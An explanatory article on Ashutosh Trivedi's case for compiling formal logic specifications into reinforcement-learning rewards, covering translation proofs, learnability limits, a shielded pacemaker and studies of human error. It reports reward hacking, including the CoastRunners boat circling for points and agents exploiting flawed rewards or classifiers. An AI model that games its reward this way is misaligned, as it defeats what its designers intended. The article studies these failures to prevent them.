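# Ashutosh Trivedi's case for formal specifications as a remedy for misspecified rewards

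## Why Trivedi wants to replace hand-written rewards

Ashutosh Trivedi, a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, works on formal methods, which use mathematical logic to design and check systems. Since at least 2018, he and his co-authors have argued that engineers who train a learning system should state what they want in a formal logic and use a proven procedure to turn that statement into the numerical reward the system learns from.

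### Rewards, policies and formulas

These systems use reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The algorithm usually multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count more.

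Trivedi's alternative starts from labels, which are basic true-or-false facts about a state, such as "goal" or "trap". Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines labels into statements about a whole run, the endless sequence of states the agent passes through. The operator G ("globally") means that something holds at every step from now on, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some step, now or later. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), which Trivedi co-wrote, gives the requirement (FG goal) and (G not trap). The first half means that from some step onwards the agent stays at the goal, and the second means that it never enters a trap. Such a formula is a specification, which any run either satisfies or does not. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that it produces a run that satisfies the specification.

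Expressing the same requirement in numbers takes more guesswork. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and a penalty of 10 for falling into the trap, from which the agent cannot escape. A short route reaches the goal in 2 steps but ends in the trap one time in ten. A long route takes 10 steps and is safe. Reaching the goal after k steps and staying there has a value of γ^k/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 the short route has an expected value of 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 6.48 (the second 8.1 is the discounted penalty), against 3.49 for the long one. The agent therefore learns to take the short route, and the designer would have to raise the penalty above about 47 to make it prefer the long one. With γ = 0.99, however, the long route has the higher value even with no penalty for the trap. Satisfaction probability needs no such tuning because it is 1 for the long route and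 0.9 for the short one, whatever the discount factor.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), which Trivedi co-wrote, gives an example of a misspecified reward. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling electrical wire blocks the direct way between two of them. The robot can double back through the other rooms, or it can try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of disabling itself. If the designer rewards each completed round, trying to fix the wire can have the higher expected return, because the shorter circuit brings later rewards sooner.

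### The boat race

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designer wanted. Reward hacking, which some of the papers call specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting such a mismatch. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

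The learning algorithm worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) says that, in general, such behaviour comes from misspecifying the task, and that an algorithm that finds the loophole is working well. Clark and Amodei proposed remedies that did not involve logic. They suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people rate its behaviour, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games.

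In the reward-machine paper, Hahn and colleagues in Trivedi's group observe that the game's designers rewarded hitting targets on the assumption that the player would want to finish, but nothing in the reward encouraged finishing. They propose keeping the points but making them conditional on a formal requirement that the agent eventually finishes the race. This would rule out circling forever, but not obviously circling for a very long time, since "eventually" sets no deadline and the agent scores more in the lagoon than on the course. A designer who wanted a fast race would have to specify that as well.

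### How experts write rewards

The boat example alone is poor evidence of how often designers go wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 30 people with RL training at four US research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The task was to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings, and a reward function of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

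A correct reward function could simply give 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added other rewards or penalties to steer the learning. The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and compared its score on the real task with the best achievable score, for all 12 placements of food and water. Sixteen of the 30 reward functions (53 per cent) failed this test. Most of the failures appeared only in the hard placements, as 25 reward functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners but 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

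The usual cause was that participants misunderstood how the algorithm uses rewards. About 83 per cent rated how good each state was in itself, but the algorithm adds the rewards up over time. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, considering it a middling state. Under that reward function, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

Booth and her colleagues also found that people fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68 per cent) had tried and dropped a reward function that did far better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate simulation, the team ranked 5,196 reward functions by performance, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order), which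 suggests that the flip in the two-route example above is not unusual.

The study used the term "expert" loosely. The group included 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates, and passing a course that covered RL in depth was enough to qualify. The study also covers only one toy task and one hour of work. But professionals also commonly design rewards by trial and error. In a survey by the same team, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

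The study is limited as evidence for Trivedi's case because no group of participants wrote formulas, so it doesn't measure whether people make fewer mistakes in logic than in numbers. The task is also not especially well suited to LTL. "As many steps as possible" is a quantity, and the nearest simple formula, GF not hungry, requires only that the agent eats again and again, however rarely. Other researchers have looked for a remedy that keeps the reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners working in a modified Hungry Thirsty world received a metric meant to help them pick the reward function that fits another person's preferences.

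### What Trivedi has said

Trivedi objects to hand-written rewards partly because of who writes them. In the abstract of his colloquium talk *Theoretical Foundations of Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, he describes non-experts who have to work out the requirements and translate them into rewards "under significant time pressure". The abstract is undated, but he gave the talk while he was still an assistant professor. His worry is reasonable, given that Booth's trained participants failed half the time on a reward made up of four numbers.

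The best-known comparison in this line of work likens writing a reward by hand to programming in assembly, the low-level code that mirrors a processor's own instructions. It appears in *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a software tool for testing reward schemes. The paper argues that an engineer should instead write the objective in a formal language and have software "compile" it into a reward. It acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the abstract of the funded project sets two standards for such a compiler. The translation must be faithful, so that greater reward means a higher probability of satisfying the objective, and effective, so that the agent learns quickly and reliably.

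By 2023 the group was linking its work to the literature on reward hacking. In *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) call the difficulty of translating a designer's intent into a suitable reward a key shortcoming of RL, citing Clark and Amodei among others. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues make the most recent version of the case in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (March 2026). They write that crafting rewards manually is "often tedious and error-prone" and that a formal, unambiguous language is the more principled alternative. The case has hardly changed, and Trivedi and his co-authors cite other people's evidence for it, while their own experiments measure algorithms. Among other researchers, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) open their tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, with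 much the same objection to reward functions.

Trivedi states his aim more broadly on his personal web page, which is undated but was online in October 2025. He contrasts his work with the industry's efforts to build artificial general intelligence, and says he designs "precise, transparent, and verifiable" ways for people to communicate goals and constraints to AI. One of his examples is a pacemaker project that replaces hand-crafted rewards with formal safety requirements.

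His public statements do not go much further than this. They are mostly introductions to technical papers and descriptions of a research programme, and the dangers he describes in them are specific to certain kinds of system: a self-driving car that has to decide when to brake, a medical device, software that predicts whether someone will reoffend. The announcement of his campus radio interview on the *Probably Novel Podcast* gives the subject as the lack of robustness and correctness guarantees in learning systems. Although he cites the boat race, he takes no position in these statements on catastrophic risk from AI or on how to align a general-purpose system.

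### The argument in four premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. People who translate a requirement into rewards by hand often make mistakes.
2. A formula in logic has one exact meaning.
3. For some translations from formula to reward, a mathematical proof shows that they are faithful: a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.
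4. After training, software can check the learned policy against the same formula.

An engineer should therefore write the formula and leave the reward to the procedure.

Booth's study supports the claim about mistakes, but only for one small task. The claim about exact meaning is true by construction, because the definition of LTL determines whether each run satisfies a given formula. That doesn't guarantee that people will read the formula correctly. FG goal requires the agent to eventually reach the goal and stay there. Swapping the first two letters gives GF goal, which is just as exact but lets the agent leave the goal any number of times, as long as it always returns.

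A translation from LTL to rewards needs to be proved correct, because a plausible one can bring back the error it was meant to remove. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published an early translation in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that an agent trained on it may miss the best policy. Checking the result has the most awkward requirement, since it takes a finite model of the environment, including its probabilities, and engineers often turn to RL because they have no such model. The tool in the Mungojerrie paper needs one because it uses a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a policy satisfies the specification.

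"Replace" is also a little too strong for what the group now proposes. In an example from *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, a robot must keep visiting a clean and a dirty laboratory and pay a fee for decontamination in between. The robot would gamble on a risky short cut if it had no formal requirement, and it would keep putting off the dirty laboratory to avoid the fees if its visits earned no reward. The designer therefore needs both a formal requirement and rewards, and somebody still has to choose the reward values.

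If all four premises hold, the engineer can expect fewer errors in translating the requirement into a reward. The requirement itself may still be wrong, just as a compiler spares programmers the mistakes of assembly but will still translate a wrong program. Trivedi and his co-authors accept this. Hahn and colleagues write in the reward-machine paper that specification gaming cannot be eliminated beforehand, though catching an agent at it can point the designer to a missing constraint. Booth, who uses "specification" in a wider sense that includes reward functions, warns in the abstract of a talk at Oregon State University that specifications may require too much, too little or the wrong thing. In the goal-and-trap example, a faithful translation gives the agent the best possible chance of reaching the goal while avoiding every state labelled "trap", but it does not protect against a dangerous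 state that nobody labelled.

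## Turning a logical specification into a reward

Trivedi's case depends on a proven faithful translation from formula to reward. Hahn and colleagues in his group supplied one in a 2018 paper, presented at the TACAS conference in 2019. The translation handles every omega-regular objective, meaning any requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. This includes every requirement that an LTL formula can express.

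### From formula to sink

Software first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state device that reads the labels of a run step by step and accepts the run if it infinitely often takes a transition marked as accepting. For (FG goal) and (G not trap), three states are enough: waiting, committed and failed. The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves permanently to "failed" if it reads "trap". While waiting, it may jump to "committed" at any step, which amounts to a guess that the agent will stay at the goal from then on. After that, every step at the goal is an accepting transition, and any other step leads to "failed".

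The guess is unavoidable because no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise FG goal. Unrestricted guessing would be a problem, since a good guess might depend on what happens later in the run. Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic automata, which require no guesses after an accepting transition, and they choose a kind for which an agent can guess well from the past alone.

Next, the automaton runs in parallel with the MDP. Each state of this combined system, called the product, pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The automaton's guesses become extra actions, so the agent learns when to commit to a guess as well as where to move. The software can update both parts of the pair as the agent moves, without knowing the transition probabilities.

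The software then adds one new state, the sink. Every accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1, and continues as before with probability ζ. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and no other reward. Finally, an ordinary RL algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, trains on the resulting environment.

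A run misses the sink n times in a row with probability ζ^n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1. In the earlier example of two routes to a goal, each route's score equals its satisfaction probability.

### Why the sink is needed

It would be simpler to pay the agent 1 for every accepting transition. Hahn and colleagues describe two policies that show the problem. Policy A takes an accepting transition every ten steps without fail. Policy B takes one at every step, but with probability 0.5 it never takes any. A is better, because it always satisfies the formula, yet the simple scheme prefers B:

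| Reward scheme | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per accepting transition, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 50 |
| 1 per accepting transition, γ = 0.999 | 99.6 | 500 |
| Sink, no discounting | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sink with ζ = 0.99, γ = 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Sink with ζ = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Moving the discount factor γ towards 1 does not fix the simple scheme, because B's lead over A approaches five to one. Adding the sink ranks the policies correctly, but a poorly chosen γ can undo this, as the fourth row shows. When B succeeds, it reaches the sink about ten times sooner than A, so γ must be much closer to 1 than ζ is.

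According to the theorem in the 2018 paper, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability. In the proof, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability a reaches the sink with a probability between a and a + (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. The probability of reaching the sink can therefore overestimate the satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ)f. Once this is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, the overestimate cannot change which policy ranks first.

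A policy that produces five accepting transitions and then no more never satisfies the formula, but it reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ^5, which is 0.97 at ζ = 0.5 and 0.05 at ζ = 0.99. At ζ = 0.5 it therefore scores higher than a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, but at ζ = 0.99 it scores lower. The ranking switches at about ζ = 0.63, while the bound in the proof requires 0.82.

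An engineer cannot calculate the threshold in advance, because both f and the gap depend on the transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main drawback of the approach and note that people in practice pick a large default. The one exception is when some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1. Every ζ then works in theory, because a policy that is certain to reach the sink is also certain to satisfy the formula.

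Even then, the learning algorithm can fail if ζ is low. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state model in which the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends where there are none. The second has none until its final states, where they recur forever. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, Q-learning rated the chains as equally good, and the resulting policy mixed the two and satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. Q-learning picked the second chain, which satisfies the objective, only as ζ approached 1.

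A high ζ delays the reward. At 0.99, the agent takes an average of 100 accepting transitions before it receives any. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues offer two ways to give reward earlier. One keeps the sink but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, which multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, 1/(1 − ζ), and so preserves the ranking. The other drops the sink and gives 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. With ζ = 0.99, policy A then scores 100 and policy B 50. Rewarding accepting transitions is therefore harmless if the discount depends on how many the agent has already taken, but the simple scheme goes wrong because it discounts by elapsed time.

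### A published translation that failed

Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 translation used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, and each pair has a bad set and a good set. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. The translation made a separate reward function for each pair, which penalized bad transitions and rewarded good ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, at least one of these functions will lead the agent to such a policy, given a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

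Hahn and colleagues refuted this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are labelled g0 and g1, and the opposite corner is labelled b. The formula, ((FG g0) or (FG g1)) and (G not b), requires the agent to settle in one of the neighbouring cells and never enter b. The agent can rest or "go", which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and otherwise to the other cell in its column. The right policy is to go once and then rest, which always satisfies the formula.

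Each reward function, however, treats only one of the two cells as a success. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent trains on the function for g0. If it lands in g1, staying there earns no more reward than falling into b, so it leaves. It then enters b half the time and otherwise returns to the start for another try. The agent therefore satisfies the formula with probability 2/3 instead of 1. Training on the function for g1 gives the same result, and a larger penalty does not help.

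The translation also fails in a second example, even though the automaton has only one pair and no bad transitions. As in the comparison of A and B, a risky policy collects rewards more often than a safe one. The 2018 paper also found that a later extension of the method by other researchers can miss the best policy. An engineer using either method could therefore write a correct formula and still train the agent on a misspecified reward.

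### Checking the learned policy

The group's tool, Mungojerrie, can catch such failures after training. The user supplies an automaton or an LTL formula, and a model of the environment written in the input language of the PRISM model checker. The agent learns by interacting with the model without seeing its probabilities. After training, the tool fixes the agent's choices according to the learned policy, which leaves a Markov chain, a system with probabilities but no decisions. A model checker then computes the exact probability that this chain satisfies the objective.

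In the example from Hahn and colleagues' tool paper, a gambler with 5 units makes fair bets and wants to reach 7, but will quit if her wealth drops to 1 more than once. The tool learned a strategy that never lets her wealth fall to exactly 1, and the checker can confirm that it succeeds with probability 5/7, the best possible. The tool also includes Sadigh's reward scheme so users can compare it with the faithful schemes, but warns that it may produce sub-optimal strategies.

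The checker also reveals differences between faithful translations. For the objective (FG x) or (GF y), Hahn and colleagues compared two automata that accept exactly the same runs. The model had 108 decision points in two long chains, and in one chain the agent sees x for a long time before seeing only y. One automaton can lead the agent to commit too early to the guess that x will last. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with that automaton mostly found policies that succeeded with probability 0.5, while with the other it reliably found one that succeeded with probability 1. The theorem covers both automata because it concerns which policy maximises reward, not how soon an algorithm finds it.

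This checking requires a finite model, and with that model Mungojerrie can also compute the best policy directly, without learning. The check is therefore easiest to do where RL is least needed. It is most useful for testing reward schemes on small models before relying on them elsewhere. An engineer who trains a robot in the real world could still check its policy against an approximate model, but the result would be only as accurate as the model.

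### Learning in a single endless run

In their 2026 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Kazemi and colleagues address a mismatch in the earlier translations. An omega-regular objective describes an endless run, but training usually discounts future rewards and regularly resets the environment to its starting state. Discounting favours the short term, and a discount factor close enough to 1 to correct this makes many algorithms slow or unstable. Resets are also impractical for processes that run continuously, such as industrial ones. Kazemi and colleagues therefore maximise the average reward per step over one uninterrupted run.

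They cover only a class of requirements called absolute liveness specifications. A run that satisfies one of these still satisfies it after any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the front. FG goal and GF goal qualify, since early mistakes do not affect whether a run satisfies them. G not trap does not qualify, because a single early visit to the trap violates it. An engineer can make any satisfiable formula fit by putting F in front, but this changes its meaning. For example, F((FG goal) and (G not trap)) allows the agent to enter the trap any finite number of times before it settles at the goal.

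The main result also assumes a "communicating" MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. This rules out permanent damage and makes it safe to give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, as the new scheme does. Without this assumption, average reward would give policy A 0.1 and policy B 0.5, repeating the simple scheme's error. Alur and colleagues proved that for GF b, no reward machine (a finite-state device that issues rewards based on the run's history) that reads only labels can preserve the best policies in every MDP under average reward. In a communicating MDP, however, an agent that landed in B's bad half could always get out. Every absolute liveness specification then has a best satisfaction probability of either 0 or 1, so the agent has nothing to gain from a gamble like policy B's.

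One remaining obstacle is that the automaton may get stuck even when the environment does not. If it takes a transition that assumes the agent will stay at *a* forever, it may have no way back if the agent leaves. Kazemi and colleagues give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton, but not the environment, to its starting state. Each use incurs a penalty, which must be large enough that the agent does not gain by restarting endlessly. The required size depends on the MDP, so the engineer does not know this threshold either.

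The experiments compared the new method with the 2018 sink construction and a method by Bozkurt and colleagues on ten small problems. Without environment resets, the team tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each problem, training for 10 million steps each time. On every problem, some combinations for the new method reached probability 1, while on many problems none worked for the older methods. This is a real advantage but not a surprising one, since the older methods have no guarantee without resets. When the team allowed the older methods resets and tuned all three methods by hand, the new method was fastest on three of the ten problems. It took 1 second on one small grid, compared with 20 for the sink construction, but 16 seconds on the "doublegrid" problem, compared with about 3 for each of the others.

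### How much can a learner guarantee?

The most serious theoretical objection is that many LTL objectives cannot be learned with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which some algorithms provide for discounted rewards. The user of such an algorithm chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "The label holds now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F goal and G not trap do not.

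Their illustration uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions can lead to the goal. In each, the agent waits in a state where one action leads to the goal with a small probability p and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Until it has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which action is which. If p is one in a million, the agent has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one in 10,000 steps. For any fixed number of steps, a small enough p makes that chance negligible.

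Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, and they attribute this to a lack of robustness. If an action is certain to keep the agent safe, repeating it forever satisfies "always safe" with probability 1. If it fails once in a billion steps on average, the probability is 0, because a failure will eventually happen. Such a small change in the environment has little effect on the value of discounted rewards, because they give almost no weight to the distant future. This makes discounted rewards learnable, but it also makes them a poor substitute for LTL.

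These results are consistent with the faithfulness theorem, but they mean that, without further knowledge of the environment, nobody can say how many steps the agent will need to get close to an optimal policy.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, accept the impossibility results but argue that the numbers of states and actions do not fully capture an environment's complexity. They add a third quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under any fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps a run needs to visit every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε, under the slowest policy that chooses its action from the current product state alone. In the example with rare events, T grows as p shrinks.

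Given T, their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led straight to success, which leads the agent to explore unfamiliar parts of the environment. It repeatedly computes the best policy for the estimated model, follows it for T steps and updates the estimates, until it has enough samples of everything the policy can reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best. The number of samples needed is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

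The guarantee requires many samples. In one test, the agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap, which gave a product with 12 states, 4 actions and a T of 19. With ε = 0.05, the formula in the paper requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and the run took about 40 minutes. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best. The learned policy was optimal in every run, though, and Perez and colleagues suggest that far fewer samples would be enough.

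The engineer also has to know T, or at least an upper limit for it. The paper derives a limit from the number of states and the smallest transition probability, but it is extremely loose. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the grid needed 19. Because the required number of samples grows with the square of T, the engineer would need a much better estimate of how quickly the environment settles down to get a usable guarantee, and that estimate would have to come from something other than the agent's training.

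## Writing the specification and finding its errors

A faithful translation makes the agent pursue whatever formula the engineer wrote, so an error in the formula becomes an error in the agent's behaviour. Getting the formula right takes a lot of work, as Trivedi's main application, the cardiac pacemaker, shows.

### From a requirements document to automata

In a healthy heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the upper chambers (the atria) contract and then, after a short delay, the lower chambers (the ventricles). A dual-chamber pacemaker senses both and sends an electrical pulse, called a pace, when an expected beat does not arrive. It must keep the heart above a lower rate without driving it past an upper rate, and it must ignore its sensors for short periods after each beat. In 2007 the manufacturer Boston Scientific published requirements of this kind in English as a challenge for researchers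 in formal methods.

LTL can express the order of events but has no direct way to measure the time between them. Trivedi's group therefore uses duration calculus, a logic whose formulas describe intervals of time. It can measure how long an interval lasts, how long a condition holds within it and how often an event occurs in it. Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give this example of a limit on heart rate:

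□[(ℓ = 60) → (60 ≤ Σhb ≤ 100)]

Here □ means "in every interval", ℓ is the interval's length in seconds and Σhb is the number of heartbeats in it. Every 60-second interval must therefore contain between 60 and 100 beats. But this allows a heart to beat twice a second for 30 seconds, stop for 30 seconds and repeat the pattern, because every 60-second interval would still contain 60 or 61 beats. The English sentence behind the formula has the same gap. This is only an introductory example, and a real pacemaker specification closes the gap by limiting the time from one beat to the next.

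In *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023) wrote Boston Scientific's dual-chamber pacemaker requirements in duration calculus. Full duration calculus is so expressive that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula can be true. Pacemaker requirements are easier to handle because each atrial beat restarts the timers and every timer has a limit. Software can compile formulas about such bounded periods into automata with stopwatches and check whether an automaton accepts any run.

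The researchers turned each requirement into a separate automaton because a single combined one would have been impractically large. They ran the automata side by side in two difficult situations. In one, the pacemaker paces the atrium and then senses activity in the ventricle during a short safety window, so it must pace the ventricle when the window closes. In the other, a ventricular signal arrives so early that the pacemaker must ignore it, and an early atrial beat follows. The next ventricular pace is then due before the upper rate limit allows it, so the pacemaker must delay it. The automata behaved correctly in both situations.

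Earlier attempts to formalise the same document had gaps. *From Text to Life* (Komp, 2024), a dissertation that Trivedi supervised, describes one version that left out the periods in which the pacemaker must disregard its sensors. Another seemed to cover the whole document, but its author never verified it. A third required simulation to find deadlocks and faulty logic, because proofs were not enough.

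### A shield and a hand-written reward

Dole and colleagues then used their 2023 specification to build a shield, a component that blocks an agent's forbidden actions during training and use. The software treats the specification as a game between the pacemaker and the heart. It finds the situations in which the pacemaker can always keep to the specification, whatever the heart does, and blocks any action that would lead outside them. The agent can choose any other action.

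The test case was a heart condition in which every third ventricular beat is missing. A standard pacemaker supplies it, but at a fixed lower rate instead of in time with the patient's own rhythm, and patients can feel the difference. To let an agent improve on this, the researchers relaxed one requirement, letting the pacemaker pace the ventricle at any time during the waiting period after an atrial beat. They trained the agent on a simulated heart that also sped up and slowed down at random.

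In a run of 5,000 time points, the agent paced two time points after each missed beat, or later if the upper rate limit required it. At time 834, for example, the atrium beat and the ventricle followed seven time points later. At 884 the atrium beat again, but no ventricular beat came at 891, and the agent paced at 893. The requirements forbid pacing immediately after an atrial beat, during the blanking period. The agent often tried to pace then, but the shield blocked these attempts.

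In this experiment, the safety limits came from the logic, but the researchers still wrote the reward for comfort by hand. The agent received more reward the more closely its paces matched the heart's own rhythm. The researchers also built the two-step delay into the reward so that the pacemaker would not pace over a natural beat. The agent therefore had to learn to follow a changing rhythm, but not what delay to use.

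The 2021 paper therefore better fits the claim on Trivedi's web page that formal requirements replace hand-crafted rewards in the pacemaker project. In that paper, Dole and colleagues give a faithful translation from restricted forms of duration calculus to rewards and use it to train a simple pacemaker. An engineer could try to do the same for comfort, with a formula requiring a pace within two time points of the missed beat, but someone would still have to choose that limit.

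### Learning the reward from examples

The group has acknowledged that writing such specifications is hard. Komp, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, a paper Trivedi co-wrote, call it "notoriously difficult" to capture requirements in automata or logic. They add that the 2023 work did not address errors in translating the requirements. (They also say that the 2023 automata served as the reward machine, although that paper used them as a shield.)

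Their alternative is based on the idea that heart specialists can recognise a faulty recording more easily than they can write a formula. They train a neural network on labelled traces (step-by-step records of the heart and pacemaker) to judge whether the pacemaker's latest action was correct. The network's output then serves as the reward for an RL agent.

The researchers simulated 11,000 traces, covering a healthy heart and five disorders. In 6,000 of these traces, they omitted a pace or added one at a random point. They compared an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, with a transformer, the type behind today's language models. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with false alarms and missed errors. The LSTM scored 0.95 to 0.96, depending on how many earlier steps it was given, and the transformer scored 0.78 to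 0.85.

Despite these scores, the agents made no wrong or missing paces in testing. The paper reports 350,000 test steps, or about 2.75 hours of operation, but the rows of its results table add up to 300,000. All eight training runs, including those with the weaker transformer, produced the same controller.

However, the traces came from an automaton built from the 2023 specification and no clinician labelled them, so any error in that specification would also have been in the labels. The experiment shows that a network can recover the rules of a formal specification from examples, but it does not show whether a network could learn them from clinicians' judgements.

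A learned classifier, like a hand-written reward, is a proxy for the requirement. Even the LSTM misjudged about one action in twenty. It was trained on randomly placed errors, but an agent seeking reward may settle on the errors the classifier misses. This did not happen with a pacemaker that has only three possible actions, but a more complex device would offer more opportunities for it. For safety guarantees, Komp and colleagues refer the reader to shields and formal verification, both of which require the formal specification that their method was meant to avoid.

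### How well people read and write temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither he nor the audience noticed. They then tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. Participants translated short English sentences into formulas and short formulas into English. Students got 47 per cent of the translations into formulas wrong, and 23 to 24 per cent of the translations into English. For the researchers, the figures were 28 and 15 per cent.

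The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. For example, a person might write "whenever the door opens, the alarm sounds" as door → alarm, which applies only to the first moment of the run. Students also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the students in the main survey thought that x could continue forever.

These error rates probably overstate how often people go wrong in practice, because the researchers chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round, and the participants had no tool to check what their formulas meant. But a pacemaker specification is far longer than anything in the survey, which leaves more room for error. The students' error rate in writing formulas and the failure rate in Booth's study of reward functions aren't comparable, even though they are close, because the tasks are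 too different.

To check a formula, a reader must understand what it says and work out whether it guarantees the intended result. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people tried to do this with specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with time limits and numerical measurements. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win the game, whether some such plans would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

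Participants' average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given a score of about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

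The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to do somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Most of the others came from the general public and had only a short introduction to the notation, so the result applies more to a device's users than to verification engineers. It still counts against Trivedi's description of formal specifications as a "transparent" way to communicate goals. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

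### Translation by a language model

Komp's dissertation explores whether a language model could do the translation, using cataract surgery as an example. Two ophthalmologists wrote a description of the procedure, and Komp gave it to ChatGPT 4.0 with short records of the tools surgeons had used and some examples of LTL. The model produced a formula of the form G((forceps or knife) → X(...)), where the dots stand for the tools that should follow, one step at a time.

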